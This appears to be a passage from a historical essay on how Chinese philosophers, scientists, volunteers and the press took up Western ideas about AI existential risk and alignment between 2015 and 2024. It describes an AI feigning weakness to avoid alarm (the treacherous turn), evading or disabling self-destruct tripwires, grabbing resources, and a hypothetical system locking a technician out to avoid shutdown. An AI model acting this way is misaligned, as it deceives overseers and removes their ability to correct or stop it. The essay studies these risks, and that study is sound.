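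Zhai and Peng say that strong AI, if anyone ever built it, would be conscious and therefore a person, entitled to the same rights and standing as any human being. They answer the objection that such beings might wipe humanity out by saying that people would have found a new way of having children, and that descendants replace their ancestors all the time. Even if the new beings rebelled and conquered their makers, Zhai and Peng would compare it to earlier conquests of one people by another, and would not call it the end of humanity.

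Zhai and Peng's position is closer to Bostrom's than it sounds. His definition of existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a future of flourishing artificial minds need not count as a catastrophe. The case he fears most is a machine that plans brilliantly towards a worthless goal without experiencing anything. It fits neither of their two categories, because it is too capable to be a tool like a dam and no one has reason to welcome it as a descendant. Zhai and Peng need to show that a machine can't pursue a goal against opposition unless it is conscious. AlphaGo poses a difficulty for them, because it pursued victory against the best human players and, by their own account, had no mind.

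Others dismissed the danger on the same assumption, with less philosophical argument. At a 2018 event in the Chinese lecture series SELF格致论道, an audience member asked whether the internet might become conscious once it was complex enough. Liu Feng, one of the speakers, answered that European scientists had already wired many simulated neurons together without producing consciousness. He said nobody had a scientific path to it, so some of the fears were 杞人忧天, a proverb about a man from the state of Qi who worried that the sky would fall.

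Harari's Chinese readers had more reason to discuss consciousness, because he writes about it at length. An engineer at the Wenhui event asked Yu Hai about Harari's lecture in Beijing two days earlier, in which Harari had said that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. In his answer, printed in 文汇报 (2017), Yu agreed with Harari that existing machines have intelligence without consciousness, and said that Harari's prediction failed unless the inorganic beings somehow acquired consciousness. He said that a machine might learn what people like, but could not understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He accepted that algorithms could manage most people, whose habits are largely routine, but said they could never manage the few who write the algorithms' rules. He trusted those few not to let their creation destroy humanity. Bostrom would question that trust, since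 people can build something dangerous without intending to.

Marxist writers had their own reason for treating AI as an instrument. In *人工智能:统治人类还是服务人类?* ("AI: to rule or to serve human beings?"), Yuan Wei argues from historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society organises production shapes everything else in it. Yuan holds that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people use it, which ultimately depends on the mode of production. This is a strong reply to fears about unemployment or surveillance, which depend heavily on who owns the machines, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who asks whether a sufficiently capable machine would do what any owner, public or private, wanted.

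### Jiang Xiaoyuan and the tiger

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told the same Wenhui audience that AI might ultimately destroy humanity. He cited none of the Western books on AI risk, in Chinese or English, and referred instead to Einstein and to his own new book on what society should let science do. Science fiction may also have influenced him. By 2015 he and a colleague had translated an anthology of stories from the journal Nature. About ten of the stories were about AI, and most of those ended badly. He had also said that year that strong AI might become superintelligence in as little as two years, and that people would then lose control completely.

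Jiang began with unemployment. He said AI experts assure the public that new technology creates jobs to replace the old ones, but also predict that machines will take over more than 90% of all jobs. He asked whether the 90% included the new jobs. He thought mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity. His question about the 90% is a good one, but he didn't explain how social instability would lead to extinction. Bostrom's account of how a machine's goals would bring it into conflict with people is meant to provide that explanation.

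Elsewhere in the discussion Jiang suggested that a truly ill-intentioned AI might deliberately fail the Turing test so as not to alarm anyone. This is very close to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*, in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour keeps it running, and acts on its real goals only when nobody can stop it. Both ideas imply that a reassuring test result is poor evidence that an AI is safe.

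Jiang had long compared AI development to raising a tiger, from the Chinese saying 养虎为患, with keepers who tell themselves that the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He thought it more sensible to consider the danger before deciding whether to keep a tiger. Wei Hui replied that while a risk is small or still manageable, researchers think more about whether something is technically possible and challenging. He gave the example of a self-driving car that would check traffic lights on a website instead of using a camera. Anyone who hacked the site could cause a crash, but an engineer would try the idea anyway because nobody had done it before. Wei accepted one limit, saying that researchers should brake when they reached the simulation of human consciousness.

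The neuroscientist Lin Longnian, of East China Normal University, rejected even that, predicting that countries would spend heavily on conscious robots. When Yu Hai raised the possibility of extinction, Lin answered that people might destroy the machines or the machines might destroy people, with a 50% chance of each. Jiang asked why anyone should build them in that case. Lin replied that American and British scientists would carry on if China stopped, and that a country that stops developing falls behind and gets beaten, as China did a century earlier.

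Jiang, the participant most convinced that AI might end humanity, conceded this point and would not ask China to stop alone. He distinguished controversial technologies that nobody needs to pursue from those that a country now has no choice but to pursue, and he put AI in the second group. He said China should approach military AI as it had approached the nuclear weapons and satellite programme of the 1950s and 1960s. He still thought the work was bad in itself, and compared it to Einstein's support for the atomic bomb.

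### Zhao Tingyang's three conditions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, set out a fuller position in a long 2018 essay. *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of Ding's newsletter, was devoted to translating it. Ding was then a graduate student at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. The comparison with Bostrom is Ding's own. His summary doesn't mention Zhao referring to *Superintelligence*, in Chinese or English.

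Zhao begins with four near-term worries, all of which could arise from machines that do exactly what their owners want. The first is a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Philosophers commonly draw this distinction by noting that the bystander at the tram line makes a single choice, whereas a carmaker must write a rule in advance for every car it sells, and buyers may refuse a car that could sacrifice them. The second worry is unemployment, where Zhao argues that Marx failed to predict high technology. The other two are people becoming alienated from one another and AI weapons.

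Zhao's long-term worry is superintelligence, which he regards as an existential risk. According to Zhou Xuejian, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao uses the term in his 2022 book on the subject for a machine that surpasses general AI and is also conscious of itself. In Zhao's account, present AI follows rules and cannot examine them, but a machine with subjectivity and free will could rewrite its own program to suit its interests. If it invented a universal language as powerful as a human one, it could also reinterpret and redefine every other program. Zhao thinks the danger comes from this capacity for self-reflection, while Bostrom thinks it comes from capability combined with a badly chosen goal.

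Zhao proposes three conditions for safety, among others. First, humanity would need practically boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines would not have to compete for it. This addresses resource acquisition, one of the instrumental goals Bostrom describes, but Bostrom doubts that any amount would be enough. He imagines a machine told to make a million paperclips. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finishes and calculates a 99.9% chance that its count is right. Building more sensors to recount the paperclips might raise that to 99.99%, and since the machine has no other goal, it has no reason to leave the materials for anyone. A machine with a modest task could therefore still try to use every available resource. Abundant energy would also leave other reasons for conflict, because people occupy land, contain useful atoms and might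 try to switch the machine off.

Zhao's second condition is a technical one, a kind of bomb inside the AI system that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming. Bostrom discusses similar devices, which he calls tripwires, and considers them useful while a system is under development. He trusts them much less against a mature superintelligence, which might find and disable the device before triggering it. It might also leave its own program untouched and write a new one elsewhere. Developers who wanted a more capable product would also be tempted to relax the trigger, because self-improvement is part of what makes advanced AI valuable.

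A deeper difficulty with the bomb is that Zhao designed it to guard against a machine that frees itself from its original instructions, while Bostrom is at least as worried about one that follows them. The paperclip machine would try to keep its goal intact, as Bostrom expects of any such system. It could destroy humanity while running the program its makers wrote, without ever setting off the bomb.

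Zhao's last condition is a world order based on *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", a classical Chinese idea that he has developed into a theory of world government with no outsiders. Zhou Xuejian explains that it would secure the shared interests of people from many cultures, control capital and power, and use global authority to limit high-risk behaviour. Bostrom is relatively sympathetic to this condition. He argues in *Superintelligence* that rivals racing to be first will skimp on safety, and that collaboration would give them time to be careful. A *tianxia* order would also answer Lin Longnian's argument that the Americans would go ahead anyway.

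A world government would still have to know how to build a safe machine, or how to detect everyone trying to build an unsafe one. It would also need to exist before superintelligence arrived, and Zhao's other two conditions do little to delay that arrival. If the government became tyrannical, it might be very hard to remove, and a permanent global tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

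Zhao seems to have become less confident in technical safeguards. In "The Uncertain Gamble of Infinite Technological Progress", a chapter in an English volume on AI and Chinese philosophy (listed in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book*), he argued that people should stop developing any AI that can reflect on itself. He returned to the bomb in the 2022 book. By June 2026, he had written in a recommendation of a colleague's book, published by Fudan University (2026), that every strategy for dealing with superintelligence has shortcomings and may not work. He hoped that time would be "willing to wait for humanity".

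### Does Chinese philosophy make people calmer about AI?

The volume containing Zhao's chapter grew out of meetings between Chinese philosophers and AI scientists that began in 2017. Its editor, Bing Song, directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, an American-founded think tank. In her Noema magazine essay *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song tries to explain why people in China panicked less about existential risk than people in the West.

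Song's main explanation is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place human beings above the rest of nature. People who already believe in immortals, as religious Daoists do, may find a superior digital being less shocking. Song adds that constant change is normal in the *I Ching*, the ancient *Book of Changes*, and that self-examination comes first in all three traditions. On this view, humans will not make a morally sound AI until they are more ethical themselves.

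Song's account fits some of the philosophers well. Gai Fei, who writes on Daoist religion, suggested in the same volume that artificial superintelligence might join the ranks of the immortals as a "digital celestial". It doesn't fit Gan Chunsong, a Confucian who was horrified by the thought of self-aware machines asserting their superiority, and it hardly fits Zhao. Song admits that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, which makes it hard to attribute the public's present-day attitudes to ancient teachings. She cites no survey showing that Chinese people were calmer. She also notes that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will surpass humans, which is reason enough to be calm without Daoism.

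In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI"), Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, accepts that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity, but he is still optimistic (Han, 2019). He thinks popular opinion contradicts itself, because people deny that human nature must change and then despair when machines improve. He replies that humans are improving too, since they extend their own intellect by inventing AI and genetic engineering, and that from now on they must consciously advance their own evolution. Bostrom also considers human enhancement, but he expects machines to have greater potential in the end. A person edited as an embryo takes some twenty years to grow up, whereas software can change overnight. Han's optimism therefore requires humans to keep pace with machines, perhaps by merging with them, and it isn't obvious that they could.

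### The scientists: Zhang Bo, Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun

Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI group in 1978, worried about control well before ChatGPT, but mostly about controlling bad software. He divides AI into three generations. The first, built from hand-written rules, was rigid. The second, which learns from data, is fragile and hard to explain or control. The third should combine the strengths of both. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, yet "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody could reliably predict what a neural network would do. Logogram, which collects his statements, points out that he is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products and so benefits from customers' worries.

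Zhang sees a permanent tension between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. He has also warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram suspects that by this he means long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. If so, Zhang is much closer to Bostrom than his wording suggests, and some of the Chinese debate over consciousness may be about what the word means. This interpretation doesn't fit Zhai and Peng, who say explicitly that they mean inner experience.

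Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, drew the most restrictive conclusion of the three. In a short 2018 essay for the China Computer Federation's magazine, he argued that mainstream AI research had never aimed at strong AI and that nobody knew how to reach it. Even if it were possible, he wrote, serious researchers should not touch it. His argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's work. It assumes that researchers will recognise strong AI as a separate project they can decline, so it offers less guidance if strong AI arrives through a series of useful improvements to ordinary systems.

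Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), was far more hopeful. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain", a machine that would equal or surpass the human brain by imitating its structure. He saw no fundamental obstacle. Electronic devices are faster than neurons, and a machine could work without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself repeatedly. He predicted that people would know within ten years whether machines could surpass them. He hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humans and would carry them beyond their physical limits, though he admitted that whether superbrains would be "angels or devils remains to be seen". This hope conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, because Huang expected greater intelligence to bring a more generous character.

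Huang was more cautious six years later, when he co-wrote *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence") with Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and others (2021). They named three sources of danger: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable autonomous consciousness. They proposed assessing a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. They recommended that researchers make the system interpretable and strictly limit its basic values during development, then apply "motivation selection" (动机选择) and give it human values once it is in use.

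"Motivation selection" is Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* for methods that shape a machine's goals rather than limit what it can do. The phrase is unusual enough that the group probably took it from him, directly or at second hand, which would make it clearer evidence of the book's influence than a general resemblance. More importantly, engineers who plan to instil human values no longer expect a machine to acquire them just by being intelligent.

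The paper's plan was poorly developed. Logogram finds the paper confused about consciousness, because the paper describes it in one place as a useful ability to learn and in another as the source of dangerous disobedience. The paper first recommends evolutionary algorithms, which breed better programs by trial and selection, as a feasible way to instil human values. In the next paragraph, it calls this extremely difficult and says that only a complete simulation of a human brain would work.

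Huang has continued to hold both parts of his view. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, but in 2025 he said the right response to risk was to speed up the defences. When an interviewer asked whether advancing AI conflicted with making it safe, he answered that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubted that this would happen. According to Logogram, BAAI itself has not been a major producer of safety research.

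## Newsletters, Zhihu and Bilibili explain alignment, 2018 to 2024

Huang and his colleagues wrote for other researchers. At first, people who wanted the subject explained in Chinese without buying a book relied on a few volunteers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists and academics took over most of the explaining. The word "alignment" became much more common, and many new users meant something narrower by it than Bostrom or Russell had.

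### The volunteers

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018. Every week he summarised new alignment research and gave his opinion of it. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site. Zhu Xiaohu, a Chinese researcher, translated it. No subscriber count for the Chinese version has been found, and Zhu seems to have maintained it alone. When a forum user remarked in 2022 that the links to the translations now led to the English site, Zhu replied that he had just synchronised them.

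Zhu also ran a small research group called CSAGI. It studied the "ontological crisis", which arises when a machine's picture of the world changes and its goal no longer fits. Suppose a machine has to protect the people in a building, but later represents the world only as moving particles. Nothing in the new picture is labelled "person", so it is unclear what the machine should protect. Zhu hoped to analyse and prevent such failures with model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. He said that a shortage of money and researchers had slowed the work.

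Effective altruists, who supplied many of the other volunteers, were wary of reaching a large audience. In 2018 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours called for more people with knowledge of China but warned against trying to build a broad movement there. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a later post on the EA Forum, repeats the warning against "broad-based, low-fidelity outreach". It also credits the growing network of people working on China with helping to support the Chinese translations of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*. One of the network's main groups took the name Tianxia (天下), the phrase Zhao Tingyang uses for his world order. Its forums were invitation-only, so a student searching the Chinese internet would not have found them.

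In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, one participant argued for translating an introductory course on AI safety before general material on effective altruism. A reader who begins by wanting to do good has to come to like the movement's ideas, then decide that alignment matters, then decide to work on it. If, hypothetically, half the readers dropped out at each step, only one in eight would remain. The participant added that those who remained would find few structured courses in Mandarin, if any.

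A LessWrong user in China who writes as Lao Mein thought the whole effort had failed. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (April 2023), Lao Mein described forums used mostly by expatriates and people outside the country, who wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build a research field for more than five years, but Lao Mein saw no sign of one. The post names one significant organisation, Concordia, and one group doing technical alignment research, Zhu's, which its founder was funding entirely by himself.

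One commenter complained that Lao Mein had cited no Chinese newspapers or other outside evidence. When questioned, Lao Mein said that the forums in question were Tianxia's, and that it would be worth digging deeper for discussions among Chinese users. Lao Mein also begged people never to translate Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that has drawn many English-speaking readers into the subject, saying Chinese readers would find it unbearably embarrassing. Another user replied that a translation already existed and had pretty good reviews. Lao Mein's account is therefore useful on the imported movement but weaker evidence of what Chinese people were reading.

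One reply suggests that a mainstream magazine could reach far more people than the volunteers did. Its writer, who had left China in 2015, said that Sanlian Life Weekly (三联生活周刊) had recently interviewed them about AI safety, and that the interview got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. WeChat doesn't show exact counts above 100,000, so the real number may be much higher. The comments are weaker evidence of how readers reacted, because the owner of an official account chooses which ones appear. The person interviewed is the only source for both the view count and the comments.

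Lao Mein thought that Chinese people neither rejected AI safety nor found it strange, but would "talk about, briefly think over, then mostly forget" it. Colleagues called the problem interesting, said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for work on it, and went back to what they were doing. Lao Mein concluded that hiring ten graduates in Shanghai to do technical work would achieve more than hiring ten expatriates in Beijing to promote the field. These are one person's impressions of an office, but they describe people accepting the argument and doing nothing about it, a response that view counts don't measure.

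### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, known in Chinese as 安远AI, was the most organised of the early explainers. It is based in Beijing and was first called Concordia Consulting. In the 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, one of its research analysts reported that Concordia had just completed the "first ever lecture series on AI alignment in China". The speakers included Shah, Max Tegmark, Brian Christian and Paul Christiano, an American researcher who had helped develop the training method later used for ChatGPT. Concordia translated several alignment papers and essays to advertise the lectures.

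The analyst gave no attendance figures, and "first ever" is an organiser's claim. But the programme shows that Concordia wanted to reach Chinese students and engineers. It introduced them to working researchers, who could tell them which problems were open, something the volunteers' translations could not do. Concordia later opened a page on Zhihu, and a commenter cited it to Lao Mein as a sign that the organisation was active.

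Concordia also explains AI safety in China to foreigners, through a 2023 report in English, *State of AI Safety in China*, and an English newsletter. Bit Wise wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk (*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, 2024) that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse any interview with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell. But English-speaking readers seldom take an interest in what Chinese intellectuals say about governing AI.

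Concordia's analyst was hopeful about the academics. The analyst noted that the 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun's group cited *Life 3.0* and based its summary of possible approaches on *Superintelligence*, the source of its term "motivation selection". Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of BAAI, had endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, and Zhang had discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference.

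The analyst conceded that many Chinese safety researchers concentrated on robustness, which keeps a system working when its inputs are unusual, and interpretability, which lets researchers understand why a system behaves as it does. They were not studying how to specify a goal so that a machine pursues what its designers meant. Even a perfectly robust machine can pursue the wrong goal, so their research largely did not address Bostrom's main worry.

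### How the word spread

Some Chinese specialists were already talking about value alignment before ChatGPT. In 2019 Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called it the biggest challenge in AI, in an article that the ChinAI newsletter translated. Young people online were more likely to speak of "AI ethics". In a popular 2020 Bilibili video, a Tsinghua journalism student asked two young researchers at Megvii, a Chinese AI company, about the ethical problems of their work. A widely shared WeChat article about the video looked forward to when that generation would draw up perfect rules for AI.

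In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 30 March a translation had appeared on a Chinese forum for programmers, with a list of signatories including Russell, Harari and Musk. Earlier that month a Chinese academic newspaper printed an article on existential risk by Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist, and a co-author. The co-author told Lao Mein's readers that the newspaper had approached them after they wrote for Time magazine.

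A Chinese institute for AI ethics then asked people in most of the country's provinces about the letter. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that 27.39% supported the pause as proposed, 30.57% did not, and another 5.65% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models. Counting this last group, supporters outnumbered opponents by 33% to 31%. The respondents were unusually well informed: 92% had heard of large AI models beforehand, and 85% had tried a product based on one. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the general public. It does show that, in the same month that Lao Mein saw no field, a third of a technically aware Chinese sample would accept a pause.

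Chinese academics began to write introductions to alignment in 2023. That August, Xiong Deyi (2023) presented a survey, *大语言模型对齐* ("Alignment of large language models"), at the national conference on computational linguistics in Harbin. The eleven-page paper restates Bostrom's argument to an audience of chatbot developers. It starts from the two ideas that *Superintelligence* made famous, orthogonality and the convergence on instrumental goals. Xiong concludes that developers of general AI must combine cleverness (智) with goodness (善), and warns that language models have gained the first much faster than the second.

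In October, a group at Peking University published a longer English survey, *AI Alignment* (2023). Its abstract quotes the statement, signed by hundreds of experts and public figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Four of the group then wrote a Chinese survey, *对齐的理论、技术与评估* ("Theories, techniques and evaluation of AI alignment"; Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), for the 2024 meeting of the same linguistics conference. They call it beginner-friendly and offer a website with tutorials and collections of papers.

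Ji and colleagues say an aligned system should be robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. They divide the work into "forward alignment", which means training a system to have the right aims, and "backward alignment", which means checking afterwards whether it has them and governing its use accordingly. Backward alignment matters because training can appear to succeed when it has failed. A Chinese student could now learn about that problem from a free paper in Chinese, written by researchers in Beijing. Officials had picked up the vocabulary too. In 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation offered six grants of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each for work on subjects including a "value and safety alignment strategy for large models".

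Most people who came across the word for alignment outside a university probably did so in the technology press. The two leading technology accounts on WeChat, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), each have millions of followers, and larger news sites regularly republish their articles, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Follower numbers overstate readership. The study examined Chinese articles and posts about four American essays, and most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Even the lower half of that range compares well with a newsletter that had 2,600 subscribers in English.

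Commercial accounts also explained the subject differently. Shah chose papers he thought mattered to alignment, whereas AI Era has to find something new to publish every day. It covers famous scientists' warnings in between product launches, and readers may well remember the warnings as more industry news. But these accounts reached engineers who would never have joined an invitation-only forum about altruism.

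Evidence about Zhihu and Bilibili in these years is poor. No dated view counts have been found for Zhihu threads on alignment from 2023 or 2024, or for Bilibili copies of lectures by Russell or by Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers. The closest available figures are from AI Frontiers, which reports nearly 200,000 and nearly 280,000 views for later Zhihu threads on two American texts. Those figures are not reliable evidence of readership in 2023, before DeepSeek had made advanced AI a matter of national pride.

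### What "alignment" came to mean

ChatGPT gave people a concrete example of alignment. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developers then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Engineers in China and the West both call this alignment. It brings the chatbot's answers closer to what the raters want, but raters can only judge the answers they see.

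Chinese companies had another reason to focus on answers, because the regulator's standards require a bank of test questions. A company can therefore measure its progress in alignment by counting how often its chatbot refuses to discuss a forbidden subject.

Giving lawful answers is far from what Bostrom and Russell mean by alignment. In an invented case, a company puts an AI system in charge of its servers and tells it to keep the website running. The system politely refuses every forbidden question and passes the regulator's test. One night a technician tries to shut it down for repairs, and it locks him out because the website would go offline. The system is aligned by the regulator's standard but dangerously misaligned by Russell's. A rude chatbot with unlawful political opinions that always stops when told to would fail the regulator's test but meet Russell's standard. Training a system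 to give lawful answers is worthwhile for a company that wants to stay in business, but success at it is no evidence that the system would accept being switched off.

The two meanings got mixed up in a dispute from early 2024. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology, had published an article on WeChat asking what AI alignment was and whether anyone needed it. An AI practitioner who blogs as minogame replied in *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*. The reply included GPT-4's summary and rebuttal of Liu's article, and minogame thought GPT-4 had done the better job. This account of Liu's views relies on a machine translation of that summary, so the wording may differ from his.

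Liu traced the popularity of "alignment" to the quarrel inside OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days. He suspected it might have been a publicity stunt. His main objection to alignment was that nobody can say what AI should align with, because human values differ and keep changing. He also thought some machines shouldn't align with humans at all; a robot dog, for example, should behave like a dog. He feared that people would adapt to the machines' rules, and wanted only humans to keep the right to make rules.

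Liu took his definition from a book that the translation calls *Human Compatible*. The wording and the publication date of 2020 suggest that the book was actually Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, whose Chinese title, 人机对齐, means "human-machine alignment". So within about a year, an online argument was using terms from a 2023 Chinese edition. Liu's objection has force against anyone who hopes to load a complete list of human values into a machine, but less against Russell, who proposes a machine that stays uncertain about what people want precisely because nobody can write that list. People with very different values could also still agree that they want to be able to turn the machine off.

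The blogger thought Liu had failed to define the word consistently, and proposed six levels of alignment. On the first, a program follows rules that people wrote, so if anything goes wrong "you just need to grab the programmer". On the second, people can explain a system's behaviour and control its responses, which includes making a chatbot's answers fit the ethical views of whoever sets the rules. On the third, a system behaves like a person, and on the fourth it reasons like one, for instance in mathematics. The fifth level is a fully rational artificial being. The sixth is an intelligence beyond human reason, which would have to explain itself in terms people could follow. The blogger admitted adding the sixth level partly to attract readers.

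Most of these levels measure ability. A system moves from the third level to the fifth by becoming more like a capable human mind, whatever its goals. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could reach the fifth level and still have a disastrous goal. The case that *Superintelligence* is about appears only at the top level, which is presented as entertainment for science fiction fans.

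Elsewhere the blogger comes closer to the books, comparing the public version of GPT-4 to a beast in armour and arguing that OpenAI gave up some of the model's abilities to avoid blame. This implies that the training hides what the system could do without changing it. But the blogger objects to the lost ability. The blogger argues that once engineers have fitted a model to the values that serve the country's interests, the authorities should not hold them heavily responsible for what it does, and an insurance fund should pay for any harm. This scheme is sensible for harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but it offers no protection against extinction, after which there would be no one left to compensate.

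Academic articles from the same period also use the word in varied ways. Chu Jianxun, Xia Xiaocao and Wu Xifan (2024), comparing Chinese and Western practice, look forward to aligning AI values in "unity, legality, and ideology". Yan Hongxiu and Li Yang (2024), in *价值对齐是人类通往未来的"必经之路"吗?* ("Is value alignment the only road to humanity's future?"), consider alignment necessary and want it to protect what it means to be human, but warn against "techno-catastrophism". In a later paper, *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge that the human-machine alignment problem poses to DeepSeek"), a philosopher discussed how gloomy posts about married life may put young women off marriage, then tested how DeepSeek had processed such material. Posing as an unmarried woman with a good income, a home and a love of dogs, the philosopher asked the chatbot whether she should marry soon, as her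 parents wished. DeepSeek advised her to put herself first.

Whether a chatbot should side with a daughter or her parents is a real question about values, and millions of people may ask it for such advice, but the question arises even when the machine can only talk. Even writers who begin with extinction can end up discussing this smaller problem. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), an English survey that Xiong co-wrote, warns that an AI agent might monopolise resources and strip humanity of all power. In the next sentence it offers alignment as the remedy, and defines it as making sure that AI systems "produce outputs that are in line with human values". But an agent that seizes resources does harm through its actions, and could do so even if everything it wrote were impeccable.

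Xia Yonghong (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, argues by contrast in *人工智能伦理治理范式* ("The paradigm of ethical governance of AI") that value alignment, which he calls the dominant approach to AI ethics, cannot work as usually practised. He says programmers can't write human values down precisely, and machines that imitate behaviour lack the common sense to know which values matter in a given situation. He considers machines that learn from acting in the world and develop their own values, but recognises that those values might be hostile to people, which would create an existential risk (生存风险). He therefore proposes "value symbiosis" (价值共生) between people and machines as an alternative to alignment. Bostrom would ask why a machine far more capable than its human partners should keep its side of the arrangement.

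## From readers to institutions, 2023 to 2025

Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell both spoke in Beijing in June 2023. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* had by then been on sale in China for five years, and Russell's *Human Compatible* for almost three. Over the next two years, Chinese scientists signed warnings about human extinction from AI, some of them founded a national body to discuss AI risk with foreigners, and a committee under the internet regulator wrote about AI competing with humans for control. These steps are well documented, but it is much harder to establish whether the books and essays contributed to them.

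### Western authors on Chinese stages

Tegmark appeared at Tsinghua University on 8 June with David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge. Their host was Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who runs the university's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) introduces Tegmark as the author of *Life 3.0*.

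BAAI opened its annual conference the next day. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online, and the programme emphasised risks and ethics. A deputy minister of science and technology spoke at the opening. The speakers included Russell, Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton. Synced (2023) also lists Yann LeCun of Meta, who has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe people out.

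On 10 June Russell discussed safety and alignment with Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell was most concerned about the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). He also said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not understand the world, so he was evidently not claiming that they were about to take over.

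Speaking at a conference is good evidence that someone had access, but not that they persuaded anyone. However, four months after these meetings, Russell, Yao and Zhang joined Yoshua Bengio in convening a series of talks about preventing an AI catastrophe.

### The joint statements

Some Chinese scientists were already worried about AI risk before the June conference. In May 2023, Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

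The first International Dialogue on AI Safety took place in England in October 2023. FAR.AI, an American research organisation, ran it with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the conveners wanted to help prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

A statement, apparently from the same group, made the news just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November. Yao and several other Chinese academics had signed the statement, which warned that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting a system down instantly. They also wanted developers to spend 30% of their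 research budgets on safety.

At Bletchley, China's government joined the United States, the European Union and others in declaring that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is weaker than the scientists' wording, because a catastrophe can leave most of humanity alive.

The dialogue moved to Beijing in March 2024, with BAAI as a partner. Yao, Bengio and Hinton were among those who called there for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In May, the Tsinghua professors Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan helped write a paper in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". A week later, Xue's school, Tsinghua SPPM, published a full Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). It was no longer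 quite right to call the argument foreign, since Tsinghua's own professors had helped make it.

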